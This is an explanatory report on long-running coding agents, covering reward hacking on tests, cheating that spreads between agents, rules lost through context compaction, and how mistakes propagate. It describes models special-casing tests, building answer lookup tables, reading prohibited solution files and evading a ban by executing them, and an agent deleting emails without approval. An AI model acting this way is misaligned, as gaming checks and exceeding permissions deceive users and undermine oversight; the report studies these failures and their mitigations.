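The last line is the original faulty code. The two lines above it check for the price in the bug report and return the expected answer.

| Price | Visible to the agent? | Correct value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,250.00" | Yes | 1250 | 1250 |
| "3,50" | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
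| "8.99" | Yes | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| "2,400.00" | No | 2400 | Crash |

Special-casing like this lets the function pass every visible test, but the shop's import will still crash on almost any other price with both a comma and a decimal point. An agent can also fake the result or alter the test, for example by changing the expected value to whatever its code returns.

Models sometimes fake a passing result in inventive ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a test that required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 passed it by writing a new type of object that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed another contradictory test by counting how often the program had called a function and changing the answer on the second call.

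*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger example, in which Codex was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program managing the run chose the table because its visible score was higher.

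### How often agents game tests

ImpossibleBench measures how often models cheat to pass tests by giving them tasks that can't be passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues created these tasks by changing an expected value in existing tests or adding a test that contradicted another. They told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, and 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench.

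These figures apply only when a test is broken, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Later studies suggest that broken tests make cheating much more common. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another test of cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) found a cheating rate of 23.6% across eight models on nine EvilGenie problems with faulty checks. Gomez had left out models that rarely cheated, which raised the figure, but cheating was close to zero on problems whose checks worked.

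For their own benchmark, Roth and colleagues put the solutions and tests for 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded every access. They varied only the warning in the instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
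|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The "no warning" column probably overstates deliberate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were but did not forbid opening them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The behavior in the later columns is harder to excuse. Under the strictest warning, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it could execute the files because the instruction only prohibited reading them.

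SpecBench covers much bigger jobs, from a small file parser to an operating system, using models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. The measure of gaming is the gap between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the worst gaps grew with the size of the job. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

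Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The most common problem was unfinished code, which would still fail a customer who trusted the visible tests. For example, one database program handled each type of query correctly on its own but failed when a query combined them. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

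### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see each other's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a LiveCodeBench problem from ImpossibleBench with one wrong expected value in its tests. The instructions prohibited special-casing and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task properly.

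Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen their teammates' work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

After each round, the agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats, and a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

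Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents may have taken the cheat as permission and as a worked example, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the cheat passed. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

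The habit of cheating partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. That comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because a problem that is easy to cheat on will produce more cheaters and more cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence. On a second problem,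 all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

### Hidden tests and clearer instructions

Hiding the tests is the most direct remedy, because an agent cannot special-case an input it has never seen. On ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues let the agents read the tests but not change them. Performance on the original tasks recovered, though the agents could still special-case the tests. A developer can combine the two methods by giving the agent some read-only tests to work with and hiding others for the final check.

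Adding more visible tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. An agent can learn from more tests what is missing but still lack the ability to build it.

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instructions. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, they reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the prohibited files more often after a general warning than with none. Anyone relying on an instruction should therefore test it with the model and kind of task they plan to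 use.

Agents also need an acceptable way to report that a test is broken. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a SWE-bench run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Gomez compared several versions of this idea, with 360 runs of each.

| What the agents received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
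| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| One added instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| A written policy naming the prohibited methods | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and only the two Gemini models still cheated. The agents solved about as many problems as before. The study used only nine problems, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

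In a team, a warning about cheating has to reach the other agents early. When Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat, cheating fell to 20% if the cheat carried no label, but 82% of the agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

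## Keeping track of a task over hours or days

An instruction not to cheat works only while it is in the agent's context. On a long task, the harness has to shorten that context repeatedly, and a rule, a finding or a decision can disappear each time. The agent usually gets no sign that anything is missing.

### Why long tasks outgrow the context window

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 200-step run produces 400,000, which would fill the context window of GPT-5.3-Codex. Many newer models have windows of about a million tokens, but long jobs can exceed those too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs such as reproducing a research paper's code from scratch. When the team limited the context to 160,000 tokens, the OpenAI models filled it 15 to 28 times per run on average, which implies at least two million tokens in all.

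Performance can also fall before the context window is full. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long context, and they become less accurate as the input grows, even when it contains everything they need. In *Long-running Agents*, an overview for developers, Osmani (2026) calls this "context rot". A long coding run also accumulates outdated file contents and abandoned ideas, which can distract the model from the current state of the work.

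How much this matters depends on the model, as HORIZON also found for lost information. In tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about the same with limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Those limits were at most 38% of the models' context windows, so the tests don't show how the models perform when a window is nearly full.

Developers have six main remedies, and many harnesses combine several of them.

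| Remedy | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, often with the latest steps | Whatever the summary omits | A model call per summary, and work to rediscover lost details |
| Context reset | A written handover and the files on disk | The rest of the conversation | Extra tokens and delay for each fresh agent |
| Progress files and version history | Notes, finished work and saved versions of the code | Reasoning that nobody wrote down | Writing and rereading the notes |
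| Session log | The full record, outside the context | Nothing, if the agent knows what to look for | Storage, and tokens for rereading |
| Project instruction file | Standing rules, word for word | Anything nobody added to the file | Tokens in every request |
| Separate agents | Their conclusions | The evidence behind the conclusions | Extra model calls |

### Compaction

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Most harnesses do this automatically when the context window is about 90–95% full, by prompting the model to write the summary. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents with compaction, instructs the model to include progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. Its harness then keeps the user's original request, the summary and the most recent step.

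Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries with four variations: deleting old tool outputs, saving the full history to a file, removing the model's reasoning before it wrote the summary, and having a smaller model write the summary. None did better than the ordinary method. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries. Neither change clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6. The team used only three papers, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest effects.

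Earlier compaction lowered one model's score on the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Its score hardly changed on a benchmark where agents rebuild an existing program, possibly because it could recover its progress by rereading its own files.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents that use extra tokens and time to recover what an aggressive summary left out. Compaction also prevents the provider from reusing some of its stored computation, because the new prompt no longer begins with the old history.

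### Context resets and premature finishing

A context reset clears out old clutter by starting a new agent with an empty context and a written handover. The new agent relies on that handover to learn what is finished, what is broken and what to do next.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up a task early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not solve this, because the same agent continued with a shorter history and could still finish early. A fresh agent did not have the problem, so resets became an essential part of Anthropic's harness for long coding jobs.

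When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the resets had become "dead weight" that added delay, tokens and complexity to each run. Rajasekaran therefore left them out of the application-building harness described earlier, where each agent worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic does not report how often either model finished early, so this is weak evidence about how common the problem was. It is good evidence, though, that a fix can stay in use after it is no longer needed, since Anthropic built the resets itself and then found no use for them.

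Agents can also stop early for other reasons. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, preferred a GPT model to Opus for long jobs because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Removing resets is therefore safest after testing the agent without them on the jobs it will do.

### Files, logs and separate agents

A handover is easier to write if the agent has kept notes. Osmani describes an earlier Anthropic harness in which one agent set up the project and turned the request into a list of features. New agents then worked in turn, each building one feature, running the tests, adding a note to a progress file and committing the code. A commit saves a version of the project with a short message, so a later agent can see what changed and restore an older version. The commit won't show which approaches the agent rejected unless the agent wrote them down.

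A session log, stored outside the model's context, records every event in a run. In Anthropic's hosted system, the agent can fetch any stretch of the log, such as the steps just before a certain action. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

An agent may not use a complete log well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, the two models with million-token windows scored about the same as before on the papers, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. People can still use the log to find out what happened.

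A project instruction file holds rules and advice for every agent that works on a project. It is usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and most coding harnesses load it automatically. It survives compaction and resets because the harness can reload it each time.

A main agent can keep bulky work out of its context by giving that work to other agents. For example, it might ask another agent to find where the program stores prices. That agent could read 40 files in its own context and return one paragraph. This saves the main agent a lot of space, but the main agent can't check the paragraph without opening the files itself. It also has to pass on any rules the other agent needs. Salle and colleagues leave a comparison of this method with compaction to future work. Agents investigating security alerts can instead share a ledger of evidence, which a later section covers.

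### "Do not change the database schema"

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the shop's software record the currency of each supplier price. At step 3 the user adds, "do not change the database schema" (its tables and columns), because the accounting program reads the same tables. The run takes 200 steps, and the context fills up at steps 80 and 150. At step 160 the agent has to store the currency. Adding a column is easiest, but the agent could also use an existing notes field.

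| Step | Compaction | Reset with a handover | Permanent file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The instruction is in the conversation | The instruction is in the conversation | The harness copies the instruction into the project file |
| 80 | Summary: "Currency detection works. No schema changes. Next: update the import." | Handover: "Currency detection works. Next: update the import." | The harness shortens the history and reloads the file |
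| 150 | New summary: "Import updated. Next: store the currency." | New handover: "Import updated. Next: store the currency." | The harness reloads the file |
| 160 | The agent adds a column | The agent adds a column | The agent uses the notes field |

The first summary kept the instruction, but the second dropped it, and nothing later could restore it. With the reset, the instruction was lost sooner because the handover covered only progress. A heading for the user's rules would have preserved it if the agent had filled it in. RECAP's harness might not have helped, because the instruction was in neither the original request nor the latest step. The session log would still contain the user's exact words, but the agent would have no reason to search for a rule that was no longer in its context.

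Instructions about what to leave alone are especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had compacted the context at least once. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the users' feature requests but 36.8% of these instructions. If each summary keeps such an instruction with probability $p$, independently of the others, the instruction survives $n$ summaries with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.632$, the instruction has about a 40% chance of surviving the two summaries in the example. The true chance may be higher, because a model that keeps an instruction once is probably more likely to keep it again.

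The team also tracked three rules against cheating in the program-rebuilding task. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73, although the prompt asked both models to keep constraints. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why it started.

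*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can break a user's rule after compaction drops it from the summary. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when the user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

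In the team's wider tests, summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average, and at most 28.6% in real coding runs. They usually preserved late instructions better than early ones. The strongest models would probably keep more, since most of the models writing the summaries were small. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries kept 81% of constraints of all kinds.

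Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tested something close to the permanent file. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting rule into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules. On two-choice questions about what to do next, agents followed the rules 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, barely better than guessing.

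Keeping the rule in context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the email test, the agent deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. A database account without permission to alter tables would protect the shop much better than any reminder.

### A harness that adapts during a run

The harnesses described so far mostly work the same way whatever happens during a run. *openJiuwen* (2026), published by Huawei in August, describes one that changes what it shows the model as the work proceeds. When the context fills up, it shortens logs and tables by fixed rules, summarises older conversation and moves large outputs into storage, leaving a short pointer to each. It also condenses repeated actions that made no progress. After an edit, it runs the kind of error checker built into code editors and automatically adds the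 most important errors to the context.

The harness also controls when the agent stops. After each round of work, an evaluator checks whether the goal is complete, is blocked or needs another round, and separate limits cap the time and number of attempts. When the task ends, the harness can store lessons for later tasks, but the model itself stays the same throughout.

With Claude Opus 4.5, openJiuwen fixed 82.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked SWE-bench tasks. The best earlier results it lists, also with Opus 4.5, were 79.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, openJiuwen scored 87.19% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 83.8% for Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, but both the model and the harness differ between these two results. When both used Fable 5, openJiuwen scored 84.04%, which is 0.24 points ahead of Claude Code and well within the margin of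 error.

If openJiuwen's advantage comes from adapting during a run, it should be clearest on long tasks. On the 42 SWE-bench bugs that would take a person one to four hours, openJiuwen fixed 22. A much simpler harness fixed 15 with the same model and reasoning setting, but another competitor fixed 23 with a lower reasoning setting. Huawei did not test openJiuwen with individual parts switched off, so the scores don't show whether the adaptation, the tools or something else made the difference.

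### Do instruction files and memories help?

Developers also use instruction files to describe the project, hoping agents will solve more tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. Files generated by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20–23%.

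The agents did follow the files. For example, they used a particular package manager 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the right code sooner. An instruction file therefore seems most useful for telling the agent things it can't work out from the code, such as the ban on schema changes.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models and also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

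Efficiency improved somewhat. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and its average running time fell from 45 minutes to 34. These figures come from only five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues that found shorter running times and fewer output tokens with AGENTS.md files.

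Stored memories carry lessons from one task to another. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through older tasks from a project while a memory system recorded notes, and then attempted a new task. The team blocked websites that might contain the published fix. Without any memory, the agent solved 93% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with open web access and 73% with the block in place. Any SWE-bench score is therefore hard to trust without knowing what web access the agent had.

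On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and 42.6% with the best of five memory systems. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, memories from both related and unrelated work lowered the average success rate from 94.0% to 93.5%. That drop is too small to mean much alone, but the team also read failed runs and found 115 in which a memory had visibly influenced the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program.

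Giving the agent the complete records of earlier runs cut its steps by about 34%, probably because they showed how it had searched and what had failed. But on the harder tasks, the records increased input from about 6.5 million tokens per task to 16–33 million.

Other controlled tests were less encouraging. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system failed to beat the same model without memory. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable benefit from reminding a small coding agent of its last finding.

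The form of the memory may explain some of these failures. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) condensed each earlier run into about 270 tokens under four headings: finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. If the agent later failed a test, the harness also briefly showed it the old edits. With this memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% of 99 tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, and cost 17% less. The gain in solved tasks was not statistically significant. Ordinary summaries and full records gave no improvement, even when the researchers supplied the most relevant earlier run.

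The same memories seemed to hurt stronger models. The three weakest of five models gained between 1 and 4.1 points from the condensed notes, but the two strongest scored lower with them, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The team ran each model only once per setting, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The drop suggests that notes from old runs can distract a model that would have found the fault by itself, and the team recommends a short trial without memory for each new model.

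## How one mistake spreads through a run

An agent can go wrong because of a misleading note from an old run or something it wrote itself ten steps earlier. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how such mistakes spread in 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these runs, 1,851 were command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, 565 were bug fixes from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 were analyses of biological data from the BixBench benchmark. The paper calls the command-line tasks "computer use", although the agents typed commands into a terminal. The software and command-line runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

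### Marking the first mistake

Two people read each run to find the first mistake. A step counted only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to a decision that changed something, so reading a file didn't count. The decision had to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task, although a later step could sometimes return the run to such a path.

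A third person settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unclear. The readers agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the mistake. For the software and command-line runs, the team also took labels for every step from existing datasets and checked them.

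The second condition can determine whether an edit counts as a mistake. In the price import, the agent deleted every comma before it had seen a German price. Nothing it had read contradicted that edit, so the edit would not count as a mistake under this definition. It would count if the agent had already opened a supplier's file containing "3,50".

### Original and inherited mistakes

Two language models then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and command-line runs into families and labeled each mistake as either a new error or a consequence of an earlier one. The table shows the four largest families, plus memory.

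| Family | Typical example | Share of all mistakes | Share that were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An invalid command, or repeating one that failed | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | An approach that can't solve the task | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | A false assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a missing library is installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | Forgetting an earlier finding | 1.2% | 74% |

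Bad commands were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a library is installed may write a script that needs it, get an error when it runs the script, and then try three variations. Most of the mistakes counted would be failed commands, even though the wrong assumption caused them.

Reasoning and planning together accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. That fits HORIZON's finding that planning errors were the most common cause of failure. The share of mistakes that were fresh, rather than inherited from earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The two models' labels for which mistakes were fresh matched only moderately (kappa of 0.64), so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

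### Noticing and recovering

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it solves the task despite its first mistake. Of the 1,122 runs that contained a mistake, agents recovered in 30.5% and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. If nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

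The software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. The command-line agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

The team attributes this to feedback. A failing test can expose a mistake that the agent never suspected, and a passing test can confirm the repair. In the price import, the German test exposed an assumption that the agent had no reason to question. An agent restoring a damaged database from the command line gets less feedback. It may see that a table is missing, but after rebuilding the table, it gets no sign of whether every row was restored.

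Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Where the team could compare the two cases, software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and command-line agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. Telling an agent to watch for its own mistakes may therefore achieve little unless the agent also has a way to check the repair.

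Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap too. The study's counts imply that when the readers found no mistake in a run, software agents succeeded roughly three quarters of the time and command-line agents only about half, so the command-line tasks were harder to begin with. Compared with those runs, a mistake lowered the software agents' success rate by just a few points but cut the command-line agents' rate by more than half. Feedback could also explain why mistakes did less harm in software. Rahman and colleagues treat the comparison between domains as showing only the direction of the difference, because some of the samples were small.

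### Failures without a decisive mistake

Many runs failed although the readers found no decisive mistake in them. The counts marked "about" follow from the study's other figures.

| | Solved the task | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | About 780 |
| No such mistake found | About 810 | 588 |

The 588 runs make up about 43% of all failures. Their share is 50% in software, 43% on the command line and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up through several weak decisions.

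The team's definition of a mistake could also produce such runs. If every step is reasonable given what the agent knows, the readers mark nothing, even when the result is wrong. For example, the finished price import still reads "1,250" as 1.25, and an agent with no evidence about that format could fail a hidden test for it without making a marked mistake. The readers may also have missed some errors. Whatever the cause, these runs weaken the team's main conclusion, that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch and correct one early mistake. A tool that finds the first mistake also can't do much for runs without one.

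The same runs also inflate the study's rate of silent failures, meaning failures in which the run's last step looks correct. The team found that 70.7% of software failures and 87.6% of command-line failures were silent, but these figures include runs with no marked mistakes, which are silent by definition. Among failures with a marked mistake, the rates work out at roughly 40% and nearly 80%. Silent failures are still a problem for anyone who checks only the end of a run, especially as some runs that pass have done damage on the way, which the next section covers.

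### Mistakes as a chain

The step labels also show that mistakes cluster. In software, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The simplest model that fits these figures is a two-state chain, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was correct or wrong.

Let $a$ be the chance of a mistake after a correct step and $b$ the chance after a wrong one. A run of $n$ steps then avoids mistakes altogether with probability

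$$(1-a)^n,$$

if the first step has the same risk as one that follows a correct step. For 28 steps, the average length of the software runs, this gives $0.97^{28}$, or about 43%.

Over a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at a value $w$. A wrong step can follow either a correct step or a wrong one, so

$$w = (1-w)a + wb, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{a}{1+a-b}.$$

In software this is $0.03/0.626$, or about 4.8%. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only $0.952^{28}$, or about 25%, of the runs would be free of them. When mistakes cluster, more runs have none, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs.

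The table repeats the calculation for the command line and compares both results with the labels.

| | Software, 28 steps | Command line, 33 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Wrong steps in the long run, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps in the labelled data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Clean runs if mistakes were independent | 25% | 2% |
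| Clean runs from the chain | 43% | 17% |
| Clean runs in the labelled data | 54% | 55% |

The chain predicts the share of wrong steps fairly accurately, as expected, since it was built from the same steps. It is much less accurate for the share of runs with no mistakes, particularly on the command line, where it predicts 17% and the labels show 55%. Runs varied widely in length, and short ones are more likely to have no mistakes, but that explains only part of the difference. Even for a 25-step run, close to the median length, the chain would predict about 26%. Mistakes were also concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts. The 829 command-line runs with any mistakes averaged about 7.5 each.

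A likely reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. Pooling easy and hard tasks can make one mistake seem to lead to the next even if no mistake causes another. Suppose 90% of steps come from easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 10% come from hard tasks, where half are wrong. Suppose also that mistakes within each task are independent. We can then look at the step that follows each of 1,000 steps.

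| | Steps | Followed by a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy task | 891 | 8.9 |
| Correct, hard task | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong, easy task | 9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, hard task | 50 | 25 |

In this example, a wrong step follows a correct one 3.6% of the time (33.9 of 941) and follows another wrong one 42.5% of the time (25.1 of 59). These rates are close to the real software figures, even though no mistake in the example affects the next step. The rates differ only because a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard.

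The example is extreme, and real mistakes do affect later steps, as when an agent keeps debugging a script that could never have worked. But Rahman and colleagues say that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, which probably overstates how much one mistake causes the next. Comparing steps within the same run, or repeated runs of the same task, would give a better estimate.

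### METR's time horizon

According to the chain, the chance of a clean run halves about every 23 steps in software and every 13 on the command line. A step can be anything from listing a folder to rewriting a module. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures task length by how long the task would take a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not directly measure how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

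To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled contractors on software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In the form given by METR (2026) in a March analysis of its own method, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

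$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both are fitted separately for each model. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found that horizons had doubled faster since 2023, about every 131 days.

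| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last interval comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR later labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

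METR updated its results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week would be about 40 hours, more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6.

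### What the horizon leaves uncertain

Small changes to the method can greatly change the estimates for the strongest models. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because it had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

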